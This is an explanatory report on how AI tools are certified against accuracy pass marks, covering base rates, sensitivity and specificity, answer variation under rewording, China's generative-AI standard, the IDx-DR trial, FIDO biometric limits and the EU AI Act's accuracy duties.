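# Accuracy thresholds and rephrasing tests in the certification of AI tools

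## What a certificate for an AI tool claims

Certification is a formal statement by a regulator or outside assessor that a product met stated requirements when examined. Children's products, radio transmitters and medical devices go through some version of this before they reach users. Developers now also sell AI tools for work in which mistakes can hurt people, such as judging skin lesions or answering questions about medicines. Regulators have to decide which of these tools to allow on the market and on what evidence.

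The evidence is usually a test. Someone runs the tool on questions with known answers and counts how many it gets right. If the score reaches a fixed threshold, the pass mark, the tool passes. Some rules state the pass mark as a number, while others, like the EU's AI Act with its "appropriate level of accuracy", leave the developer to justify one. A tool built on a language model is harder to test because it can answer the same question differently when the wording changes. Most tests use one wording per question, but users phrase questions in their own ways.

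### From test to certificate

Certification is a form of conformity assessment. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the basic vocabulary for this activity. Their *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines it as a demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements. The object is often a product, but can also be a service, a person, an organisation or a claim.

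*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides conformity assessment into stages. Someone first examines the object: a laboratory tests samples, an inspector looks over an installation, or an auditor goes through records. The examination only produces information, so someone must then decide whether it shows that the object meets the requirements. The formal statement, ordinarily called a certificate, comes after that decision. The assessor may later repeat some of the checks to keep the statement valid, which is called surveillance. US rules, for example, require the bodies that certify radio transmitters to check them again, using samples from suppliers or the market. The body that issued a statement can also suspend or withdraw it if the product no longer meets the requirements.

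The examiner may be the supplier, a buyer or user, or an independent assessor with no interest in the product. ISO/IEC reserve "certification" for statements by independent assessors and call a supplier's statement about its own product a "declaration". They group consumer-protection regulators with users because they represent users' interests. Everyday usage is looser, and "certification" here also covers a regulator's statement, but not a supplier's declaration. According to Carnahan and Phelps, a declaration generally suits products whose failure carries little risk, or markets where penalties and recalls work well; certification can give more confidence because the assessor's decision has to be free of commercial pressure.

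A regulator may approve a product without testing it, so the score behind an official approval may come from the developer's own test. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many medical devices by reviewing safety and performance data and deciding whether the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale (*Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*). When asked whether the public could send in a worrying device for testing, the agency replied that it does not generally test devices (*If I have a concern about a medical device*, a web page archived in 2012). *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) explains that European law lets most providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies that develop the systems and put them on the market, assess their own conformity if they keep extensive technical documentation.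 Certain systems must go to a notified body, an outside organisation that the authorities have designated to assess conformity.

Whoever does the testing, the resulting statement covers only the requirements in the standard. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a standard that covers a coffee pot's cord but omits its heating element will not give confidence that the pot is electrically safe. A management-system certificate attests to how a company organises its work, such as its quality control or information security, and not to a product. ISO/IEC also note that a statement of conformity does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee.

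A pass mark is a performance standard, which sets what a product must achieve but not how it is built. Carnahan and Phelps contrast two standards for water pipes. One sets the pressure a pipe must withstand and a method for testing it, while the other requires copper of a given gauge and diameter. Only the first would let a manufacturer switch to stainless steel. Similarly, a pass mark for an AI tool lets the developer use any model and any software around it, provided the score is high enough, so much depends on what the score measures.

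### Accuracy, sensitivity and specificity

Accuracy is the share of test questions that a tool answers correctly. It is the most familiar measure, but it is easy to misread when one of the possible answers is rare. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss an app that claimed to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with "99.8% accuracy". If 2 people in 1,000 have melanoma, a program that ignores the picture and always reports "no melanoma" is right for the other 998, so its accuracy is also 99.8% even though it never finds a cancer. The share of people who have the condition, here 0.2%, is called the base rate. When it is this low, nearly all of the accuracy score comes from healthy people.

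Two further measures assess people with the condition and people without it separately. Sensitivity, which machine-learning researchers call recall, is the share of real cases that the tool detects. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the tool correctly clears. The program that always reports "no melanoma" has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%.

A device already used to check suspicious skin lesions shows the opposite pattern. Its maker, DermaSensor, has published a summary of a study at 22 primary-care sites in the United States and Australia. The study covered 1,579 lesions that doctors had chosen to biopsy, of which 224 were malignant. The device flagged 95.5% of the malignant lesions, compared with 83.0% for the primary-care doctors in the study, but it correctly cleared only 20.7% of the benign ones. The table compares the device with a rule that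 calls every lesion benign; the accuracy figures are calculated from the company's numbers.

| Measure | DermaSensor device | Calling every lesion benign |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95.5% | 0% |
| Specificity | 20.7% | 100% |
| Accuracy | about 31% | about 86% |

The useless rule is much more accurate than the device. But the device's value depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with an unnecessary referral, and accuracy gives the two errors equal weight. The figures also depend on which lesions the study included. Doctors had already judged them suspicious, so about 14% were malignant, a far higher rate than in the general population.

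### Why a language model's answers vary

A skin-lesion classifier chooses between a few fixed labels, whereas a language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far (the developer's instructions, the user's question and whatever the model has already written). The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Raising a setting called temperature gives less likely tokens a greater chance of being picked, so two runs on the same question can diverge at any word. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so the same input should in theory give the same output every time.

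Even at temperature 0, a model often gives different answers to the same request. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines reports sending one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different texts. The article attributes the variation mainly to the load on the server. A server processes requests from many users together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because the chip rounds as it goes, a different order can give a slightly different sum, which is enough to swap the ranking of two nearly tied tokens. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". Both are correct, so a change in the text need not change the answer's mark. Software that fixes the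 order of the additions made all 1,000 texts identical, though it ran more slowly.

Even with the arithmetic fixed, a model may answer differently when a question is reworded. "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?" mean the same thing, but the model processes them as different sequences of tokens and computes different probabilities, which may lead to different answers. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the source of this example, compared variation between wordings with variation between repeated runs. The study tested four models on seven equivalent wordings of each question, running each wording five times. With Qwen-3 8B, a small open model, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, two runs of the same wording differed in correctness 6.6% of the time, compared with 17.2% for two different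 wordings. Wordings disagreed more often than repeated runs in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. The four models are smaller or older than today's best, so the size of the gap may not carry over to a current product.

A score depends on how hard the questions are, how they are worded, and how much the model's answers vary between runs of the same wording. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how sensitive models are to their prompts, separates these three effects mathematically. They cannot be separated in a test that runs each question once, in one wording, because it produces only one right or wrong answer per question.

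### A medicines assistant with a 90% pass mark

The example throughout is an invented medicines-information assistant that a company has built on a language model. Members of the public type in questions about doses, side effects and combinations of medicines, and the assistant looks up passages in official leaflets and writes a reply. Users interact with the deployed configuration, which consists of the model version, the company's instructions, the leaflets, the settings (including temperature) and any filters that block certain replies.

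An assessor tests the assistant on 500 questions, each worded only one way. A grader, who may be a person or another model, marks each reply right or wrong against the correct answer. The pass mark is 90%, so the assistant needs at least 450 right answers. It gets them, and the assessor issues a certificate.

One of the 500 questions might be "Can I take ibuprofen while I am taking warfarin?" Warfarin thins the blood and ibuprofen adds to the risk of bleeding, so the correct answer is that the user should not combine them without asking a doctor or pharmacist. A user with a sore back might instead type "on warfarin, back is killing me, nurofen ok?" Nurofen is a brand of ibuprofen. These are two phrasings of one question because the same answer is correct for both, but the test contained only the first.

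The lesson of the melanoma app applies here too. Suppose all 500 questions asked whether two medicines are safe together, and 50 of the pairs were dangerous. An assistant that always answered "yes, that is safe" would get 450 right and pass, but it would miss every dangerous pair, so its sensitivity to danger would be zero.

### The argument a certificate invites

The certificate records only that, on a certain date, a certain configuration gave at least 450 right answers to 500 questions. A pharmacist who recommends the assistant, or a patient who follows its advice, wants to know about its future answers. ISO/IEC define verification as confirming that a claim about past events or results is true, and validation as confirming that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. Concluding that the tool can be relied on because it passed requires five premises.

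1. The pass mark corresponds to an acceptable risk. If the assistant is right nine times out of ten, the harm from the remaining answers is small enough, given what the assistant is for and what people would do without it.
2. The grader marked the answers correctly. Replies that the grader counted as right were right, including long replies that mix sound advice with an error or leave out a warning.
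3. The tested questions support a claim about untested ones. The assistant would do about as well on the many thousands of medicines questions that people might ask as it did on these 500.
4. The result holds for the wordings users choose. The assistant that answered the tidy question about ibuprofen and warfarin correctly will also answer the man with the sore back correctly.
5. The product in use is the product tested, and it behaves as it did in the test. The company has not changed the model, the instructions or the leaflets in a way that matters, and the assistant performs for the public as it performed for the assessor.

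The rest of the text examines these premises, starting with the pass mark.

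## Pass marks written as numbers

The simplest way to set a pass mark is to write a number into the rules before anyone runs the test, as with the medicines assistant's 90%. Existing rules of this kind differ in which errors they count. Some require only that the test score reach the number, while others require the test to show that the product's true performance reaches it, which is stricter because every score depends partly on luck.

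### China's marks for generative AI

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, came into force on 1 November 2025. It applies to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. An appendix lists 31 risks in such content. Seventeen concern discrimination or prohibited political and social content, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system or material promoting terrorism. Most of the others concern commercial wrongs and the rights of individuals, including copyright and privacy.

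Another appendix describes how to test a service. The evaluator draws questions at random from three banks and compares the results with fixed marks.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 with people checking the replies, and 1,000 with software checking them | At least 90% of replies free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
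| Legitimate questions on sensitive subjects | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

A service has to meet all three marks. The model must refuse at least 285 of 300 questions it should refuse, and it may refuse at most 15 (5%) of 300 legitimate ones. The legitimate questions cover subjects such as Chinese history, beliefs, ethnicity and gender, where a cautious developer might prefer to block everything. A model that refused every question would do very well on the other two tests, and only the 5% ceiling would stop it from passing.

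The 90% mark is in the main requirements, but the refusal marks appear only in the appendix on testing, which is labelled "for reference". On refusals, the main text only tells providers to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal content, and to answer the rest. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes in the introductory note to its English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so quickly.

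The standard sets the size and coverage of the banks, but it supplies no questions and does not specify who should write them. It applies to the companies that provide the services, and outside evaluators may use it as a reference. It also suggests that providers build a bank of risky questions and use it to improve the model, which could mean tuning the product to its own test. The main bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political, social and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. Those minimums cover 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, and whoever builds the bank decides how to distribute the remaining 870. All three banks need an update at least once a month.

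These marks measure whether content is safe in the standard's sense, not whether it is true. The standard sets no number for factual accuracy. Providers must take technical measures to reduce errors, and the evaluator checks that these measures exist. The standard is very specific elsewhere, suggesting, for example, that users should need no more than four clicks to stop a company from training on their messages.

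One partial exception would matter for the medicines assistant. For services such as medical information, the 31 risks include content that grossly contradicts common scientific knowledge. But the bank needs only 20 questions on that risk, out of a minimum of 2,000. A sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them, so an assistant that got them all wrong would lose about one percentage point.

The standard's question banks must cover every language and type of output that the service supports, but the standard doesn't require more than one wording of each question. The 90% pass mark applies to the model's direct output, before any filtering or other processing, so the score describes the model rather than the deployed configuration.

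### The goals for an eye-screening system

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, and treatment works best when doctors catch the damage early. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina and reports whether a patient has more than mild disease, without a doctor reading the images. In 2018 it became the first AI system the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis on its own. The FDA based its decision partly on the study reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018).

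The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites in the United States, and the researchers could fully analyse 819. A specialist reading centre graded separate, more detailed photographs and found more than mild disease in 198 people. IDx-DR's sensitivity was 87.2%, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of plausible true values given the number of people tested) of 81.8% to 91.2%. Its specificity was 90.7%, with an interval of 88.3% to 92.7%.

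The paper gives the goals as 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, and reports that the system exceeded both. For sensitivity, this is true only of the estimate, 87.2%, since the interval starts below 85%. The statistical plan used lower thresholds to decide whether the trial succeeded. The data had to rule out a true sensitivity below 75% and a true specificity below 77.5%, with no more than a 2.5% risk of error for each. In practice, the lower ends of the intervals had to be above these thresholds. The higher pair was the performance the researchers hoped to find, and they used it to calculate how many patients they needed. They also describe it as reflecting regulatory requirements, so it is not fully clear from the paper what the FDA expected.

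A further calculation in the paper supports this reading. Forty participants had no completed grading from the reading centre. When Abràmoff and colleagues assumed that the software was wrong about all 40, sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with an interval starting at 76.7%. They still counted this as a success, although 80.7% is below 85%. Someone who saw only the 85% goal might think the trial had shown that true sensitivity was at least 85%, but it had shown only that it was at least about 82%.

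### Error limits for fingerprint and face recognition

The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) states explicitly what must meet the pass mark. The alliance, an industry association that develops ways of logging in without passwords, certifies the fingerprint, face and other biometric systems that people use to unlock their devices. Its document list, *Resource Documentation*, marks this version as active.

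A biometric system can accept a stranger as the owner (a false accept) or reject the real owner (a false reject). Laboratories accredited by the alliance measure both errors. They also attack the system with imitations of the owner, such as deepfake videos, and count how often each type of attack succeeds.

| Certification level | People tested for false accepts and rejects | Limit on false accepts | Limit on false rejects | Limit on successful attacks of each type |
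|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLevel 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 15% |
| BioLevel 1+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 15% |
| BioLevel 2 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7% |
| BioLevel 2+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 7% |

One passage in the document assigns the false-accept limits to different levels, but its statistical section agrees with the figures above.

For both false accepts and false rejects, the highest true error rate that is plausible at 80% confidence must be below the limit. The laboratory estimates this upper bound by bootstrapping, which means drawing at least 1,000 artificial test groups from the real results and looking at how much the error rate varies between them.

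A FIDO Alliance simulation with 245 people and 298,900 comparisons between one person's attempt and another person's stored record shows the effect of the 80% rule. A product with 29 false accepts would have a measured rate just under the limit of 1 in 10,000, but the rule allows only about 23. A 95% rule would have allowed 17. The 80% rule is fairly lenient, since a system whose true error rate was exactly at the limit would pass about one test in five, compared with about one in forty under the rule in the IDx-DR trial.

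At BioLevels 1 and 2 the laboratory tests only 25 people, which is too few to support a limit of 1 in 10,000. The company must therefore claim that figure itself and support it with its own data. The laboratory checks that the claim is consistent with its own test results.

Each person in the test enrols and then makes ten attempts. The same finger lands on a sensor slightly differently every time, so the test captures some of the variation between uses. The Chinese standard has no equivalent for questions.

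### The case for a fixed number

If a developer knows the pass mark before it spends money on a product, it knows what the product has to achieve. A pass mark can also lead developers to build a better product than the mark requires. The FIDO Alliance expects companies to aim for error rates well below its limits, because a product that only just meets them may fail the test by chance.

A common pass mark should also make products easier to compare, provided the tests are alike. FIDO's accredited laboratories follow one procedure, with rules on the number of people tested and their mix of ages and genders. Under the Chinese standard, two services could both score 92% on question banks written by different people. The shared pass mark would make their scores look comparable even if one bank was much harder than the other.

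The strongest reason to fix the number early is that it leaves less to argue about once the results are in. A company that has just missed the mark will be tempted to claim that its score is close enough or that some failures should not count. To guard against this in the IDx-DR trial, an outside firm locked the software beforehand and kept the results from IDx until the end. IDx had paid for the study, and the lead author was a director of the company. In biometric systems, a company can adjust how close a match must be, and a stricter setting reduces false accepts but increases false rejects. FIDO lets the company choose the setting but requires the same one for measuring both error rates, so the company cannot pass by using a strict setting for one and a loose setting for the other.

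Companies can still influence the number before it is set. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the Chinese standard, and the editors of the FIDO requirements include people from Amazon and iProov, which sells face-verification software. Standards bodies need people who understand the technology, many of whom work for the companies that make it. The number may therefore reflect what current products can achieve as much as what users need.

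### Harmless and dangerous errors

A single pass mark gives every error the same weight. Under China's 90% mark, a model may fail 100 questions in a sample of 1,000, and a reply that promotes terrorism counts the same as one that breaches business ethics. If the bank contains the minimum of 50 questions on terrorism, a sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A model that failed all of these but handled everything else well would score about 97.5%. It might also pass the refusal test. The question bank for that test needs only 20 questions on each risk, so a sample of 300 would include about 12 on terrorism, and the model may answer up to 15 questions that it should refuse.

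The obvious remedy is to set a separate mark for each type of error, and all three sets of rules do this to some degree. IDx-DR had separate goals for missed disease and for false alarms. FIDO's higher levels allow false rejects 500 times as often as false accepts, presumably because asking an owner to try again is much less serious than letting a stranger in. Someone still has to decide how much worse one error is than another, but separate marks make that decision visible.

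Pass marks can also depend on severity, but then the test needs enough severe cases. IDx-DR detected 37 of the 38 patients (97.4%) whose disease threatened their sight, including all 16 with the most advanced form. But with only 38 patients, the confidence interval runs from 86.2% to 99.9%, so the trial could not have shown that the system met a 95% mark for severe disease.

Testing the medicines assistant would be simpler, because questions are easier to find than patients. An assessor could write 300 questions about dangerous combinations and require a warning in at least 98% of the replies. A second pass mark would have to limit warnings about safe combinations, or the assistant could pass by warning about everything.

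### Weak subgroups

An average can also hide a group of users whom the tool serves badly. Suppose 50 of the 500 test questions are about doses for children, and the assistant gets 30 of these right, along with 430 of the other 450. Its score is 92%, a comfortable pass, although 40% of its answers about children are wrong.

FIDO offers an optional extra evaluation for this problem. The false reject rate has to be below 6% in each of three age groups, two gender groups and three skin tone groups. The evaluation does not cover false accepts, and it is available only for products tested on at least 245 people. Each group may contain only about 50 people, so its error rate is uncertain, and having eight groups makes it more likely that at least one will do badly by chance. The alliance used simulations to choose a limit that would rarely make a group look different by chance, but this means some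 real differences will be missed. Pass marks for subgroups therefore have to be looser than a single overall mark, or they need larger tests. People can also give their gender as "other", but the evaluation does not analyse their results because the group is too small.

In the IDx-DR trial, Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of age, sex, race or ethnicity on sensitivity. This is weak evidence of equal performance, since a trial with 198 cases could easily miss a moderate gap between groups. The exclusions also matter, because nearly half of the 73 participants who could not be fully analysed had clouded lenses or lenses that the graders could not assess, compared with about 10% of the participants who were fully analysed. The trial separately reported how often the software could give a result (96.1% of the time), so that a system could not look more accurate by declining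 difficult eyes.

Questions can also be divided into subgroups by how they are asked. If the test contains only carefully written questions, no subgroup mark can reveal a weakness on hurriedly written ones.

### Revising the number and justifying it

A numerical pass mark can become outdated. If models improve until every service scores 99%, a pass mark of 90% no longer separates good services from poor ones. The monthly updates to the Chinese question banks keep the questions current but do not change the pass mark.

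FIDO's limits have changed repeatedly. A 2017 draft limited false rejects to 3%, which the alliance relaxed to 5% in 2020. For attacks, a 2018 draft allowed success rates of up to 20% for most types and up to 50% for any one type. The 2020 version cut this to 7%, and a year later the alliance introduced the present split between 15% and 7%. In 2023 it added deepfake videos to the attacks that laboratories must try. Fixed marks can evidently keep up with technology if an organisation has the job of revising them. But certificates from different years then mean different things, so a buyer needs to know which version and level a product passed.

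An existing pass mark is a poor guide for regulators revising it if nobody explained how it was chosen. The Chinese standard gives no reason for choosing 90% over 85% or 95%. Abràmoff and colleagues offer at least a comparison for IDx-DR's results. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same reference standard, and fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as doctors recommend. A system that finds 87% of cases in an ordinary clinic could therefore prevent a good deal of blindness despite the cases it misses. To justify a mark for the medicines assistant in the same way, a regulator would need to know how often people go wrong when they rely on a leaflet, a search engine or a busy pharmacist.

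## Accuracy levels that the provider must justify

The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no figure, so the company that makes the product must choose an accuracy threshold and justify it. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers fields like education, employment and law enforcement. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside assessment under another EU law. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect a melanoma detector to qualify this way, as a medical device. The medicines assistant might too, if its maker presented it as a tool for treatment decisions.

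### The duties in the Act

The main duties are in Article 15, whose first paragraph requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance on all three throughout the system's life. In its request to the standards bodies, the European Commission explains accuracy broadly, as the system's ability to do its intended task, and warns against confusing it with the statistic, which is the share of right answers. The duty to perform consistently is about change over time, so an assistant whose answers depended on the user's wording could still meet it if the extent of that dependence stayed the same from month to month.

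Under the second paragraph, the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues could not establish whether anyone is developing them. Under the third paragraph, the provider must declare the system's accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Those instructions go to deployers, the organisations that use the system under their own authority. If a pharmacy chain offers the assistant on its website, for example, the chain receives the instructions, but its customers may never see them.

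The fourth paragraph is the part of the Act that comes closest to covering rephrasing. It requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly those that arise from interaction with people. A typing error plausibly counts. But "on warfarin, back is killing me, nurofen ok?" is a valid question, so a provider could argue that it contains no error for the system to resist. A regulator could reply that giving two different answers to one question is an inconsistency. The text supports either reading, and there is no case law yet. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) criticises the robustness provisions for setting general objectives without metrics or acceptable limits.

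Article 9(8) requires the provider to test the system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. The provider must therefore choose a pass mark before seeing the results, though it does not have to submit the mark to anyone outside the company beforehand. The Act does not define "probabilistic", so the maker of the medicines assistant could set a threshold of 90% right answers, or it could require the test to show with 95% confidence that true accuracy is at least 90%. A score of 450 out of 500 would meet the first threshold but not the second.

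The provider makes its case in technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the required contents, which include the test procedures and data, the metrics for accuracy and robustness, and dated, signed test reports. The provider must state the accuracy it expects overall and for particular groups of people, and explain why its metrics suit the system. The list does not explicitly require the provider to justify its threshold, although an authority could demand a reason under Article 9(8). It also does not require separate results for different wordings of a question. The duty to report on groups might cover some of this, since people writing in a second language, for example, will phrase their questions differently from native speakers.

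### Who checks, and from when

For most of the uses in Annex III, the provider checks its own work. Biometric systems are the only ones on that list that currently involve notified bodies, the designated outside assessors. For products such as medical devices, the assessment follows the procedure in the law for that product, with the AI Act's requirements added. Some of those laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it follows harmonised standards, European standards that the Commission has approved for this purpose. A manufacturer of an AI product can use that option only if it also applies standards or official specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The content of the accuracy standard could therefore determine whether anyone outside the company examines the accuracy claim before sale.

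After a tool is sold, national market surveillance authorities can investigate and impose fines. These authorities and any notified body involved will see the technical documentation, but the Act does not require the provider to publish it. Smaller companies may use a simplified form for the documentation, which notified bodies must accept.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products. Its preamble cites delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities as the reasons. A system already lawfully on the market when the duties begin can stay there, and the provider can keep selling the same model, until the provider significantly changes the design. For software that is updated often, how long this exemption lasts will depend largely on which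 changes count as significant.

The same regulation may narrow the accuracy duty. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where product laws already give equivalent protection, and it may limit requirements of the AI Act, including Article 15, in those cases. Medical devices are among the products it can consider. If the medicines assistant counted as a medical device, its maker might have to justify its accuracy mainly under that law.

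### The draft standard and the guidance available now

Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards for the Act. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, a provider that follows it can claim a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume it has met the matching legal duties (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026, *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*). The provider can then point to a shared method instead of defending its own in detail.

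The relevant draft is prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness. Serbia's standards institute, ISS, is preparing to adopt it nationally. In late June 2026, the institute's page *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025) listed the draft's current stage as the close of the comment period, on 6 January 2026. The draft must still pass a formal vote by the national standards bodies, be published and be cited in the Official Journal.

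According to its published scope, the draft contains high-level requirements for AI systems in general and a method for adapting them to particular fields. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to cover how to choose, measure and validate accuracy metrics, and what to document. Neither description mentions a minimum accuracy or a rephrasing test. Committees are also preparing two technical reports on accuracy in specific tasks, one of them on natural language, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that these will establish which risks are acceptable.

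ISO's draft standard on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029-3, may offer more on perturbations. Its contents list includes sections on measuring a drop in performance and on assessing how a system responds to a particular perturbation. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that another general standard can supply enough detail for every field.

Until the European standard is ready, providers can turn to non-binding guidance. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a guide to accuracy that leaves the choice of metric to the provider. One of its worked examples is a system that judges whether complaints are true or false, for which the imaginary provider chooses the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that the system scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The example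 gives no minimum acceptable value. The guide's baselines for language models include BERT and the first three versions of GPT, which shows how quickly advice on the state of the art can date.

AESIA's companion guide to robustness applies a perturbation test to the same system. The tester takes equal numbers of true and false complaints, replaces 5% of the words in each at random with words from a general Spanish vocabulary, and examines how the output changes. The aim is to find out whether particular words trigger a wrong classification.

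This is a poor substitute for a rephrasing test. In a 20-word question, 5% is one word. If the software replaces "warfarin" with the name of a harmless medicine, the right answer changes, and a system that keeps its original answer is wrong. If it replaces "while", the question becomes odd but may keep its meaning. Few users would write either version. The tester has to know which edits preserve the meaning before treating a changed answer as a fault, and the example doesn't include a check for this.

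### Four choices behind an accuracy claim

Because the rules contain so little detail, the strength of an accuracy claim depends on the provider's decisions. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four such decisions: which metric to use, how to balance several metrics, how to measure them, and what level to accept. They argue that each decision involves a judgement about which harms matter, even when it looks technical.

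The melanoma case shows the difficulty with metrics. Besides recall (sensitivity), developers often report precision, the share of flagged cases that are real. In an invented example, a company tests two detectors on 10,000 people, 20 of whom have melanoma.

| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Healthy people flagged | 456 | 28 |
| Recall | 95% | 60% |
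| Precision | 4% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 95.4% | 99.6% |

Detector B has better accuracy and precision, but it misses eight cancers while A misses one. Detector A finds seven more cancers but raises 428 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if one missed cancer is worse than about 61 false alarms. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that this kind of weighting is ethically contested because it assumes that a patient's death can be traded against the efficiency of a health service.

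Balancing several metrics can hide the same judgement inside a formula. Developers often combine precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) into an F-score:

*F* = (1 + β²) × *P* × *R* / (β² × *P* + *R*)

A higher value of β gives recall more weight. With β = 1, detector A scores 0.08 and B scores 0.40. With β = 2, A scores 0.17 and B scores 0.50, and A overtakes B only when β reaches about 6. A company could therefore set β at 2, truthfully report that it had given priority to finding cancers, and still choose B, which misses 40% of them. An outsider would struggle to see this from the F-score alone. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore favour reporting the metrics separately, although the company must then set a pass mark for each.

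The company must also measure these metrics on test data that resembles the people and conditions found where the detector will be used. The usual method is stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen characteristics, such as sex or diagnosis, the same in each part of the data. The more characteristics the company includes, the more data it needs. A test set might have the right share of women and the right share of black patients but too few black women to show how well the detector works for them. Melanoma images also come from different cameras, and several may come from one patient. Keeping all of a patient's images in the same part of the data gives a better estimate of performance on new patients, but makes it harder to balance the images in other ways.

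The acceptable level of accuracy depends on what the detector is for. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues say that a detector that replaces yearly check-ups by a dermatologist should outperform dermatologists. A lower level may be enough if it only supplements visits to a general practitioner. "As good as a doctor" could mean as good as an average doctor or as good as the best one. If the AI does something nobody did before, the company has no existing performance to compare it with, so it must decide directly how much harm is tolerable.

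### Who should set the numbers

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that "prescriptive metrics or uniform thresholds cannot work" under the Act, because the uses it covers are too varied. This is convincing if "uniform" means one number for all high-risk systems, since no single figure would suit both an exam-marking system and a melanoma detector.

Bisconti and Galisai accept that general, or "horizontal", standards cannot set meaningful thresholds for every sector. They want separate profiles for each sector, rather than providers, to set the thresholds. The general standards would fix the process, including which kinds of test to run and what evidence to keep. A profile for clinical triage, for instance, could set a minimum sensitivity and specificity at stated base rates, while a rail profile could use the same tests with different limits.

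Their proposal would also allow a rephrasing test. They suggest that a standard might require stress tests with varied prompts, and that laboratories should report how much results differ between runs. A system would count as reproducible if its measured performance stayed stable under controlled changes, even if its outputs were not identical.

Tamponi and colleagues also want detailed standards for particular fields. They say a robustness claim must specify which aspect of performance should stay stable and under which perturbations. For the medicines assistant, the claim could be that warnings about dangerous combinations still appear when users write brand names, make spelling mistakes or leave out words. An assessor could test that, whereas "the assistant is robust" is too vague to test. Tamponi and colleagues also propose a shared repository where providers could contribute new test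 methods. This would help the rules keep up with the technology, but someone independent would have to prevent providers from adding tests that mainly make their own products look good.

The rules for IDx-DR and for biometric logins show that fixed accuracy thresholds can work when the task is narrow. A single profile for skin cancer detection would be too broad, because a melanoma detector that replaces dermatologists needs a different threshold from one that supplements general practitioners. Europe would need many profiles, and their writers would have to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed cancer. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, standards bodies usually avoid such questions, and scientists do not agree on acceptable error rates. These obstacles are serious, but they do not make thresholds for particular uses impossible.

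The European Union's 2026 amendment instructs the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and the law on their type of product together. These standards could set thresholds for particular uses, but the amendment does not require them to. Unless they do, each provider will still have to choose its own.

Private assessors could also choose the criteria. SB 813, a bill that California legislators debated in 2025, would have let the state's Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. The bill set no level of accuracy or robustness, and each organisation would have proposed its own way of judging whether a developer had reduced the risks enough. Under such a scheme, developers could look for the most lenient certifier unless the state compared the organisations' criteria.

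### Accuracy claims after sale

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can challenge an accuracy claim once a product is on sale, under its powers against deceptive business practices. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing found that the tool was right only 53% of the time on general-purpose text. The settlement barred Workado from making claims about the tool's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence.

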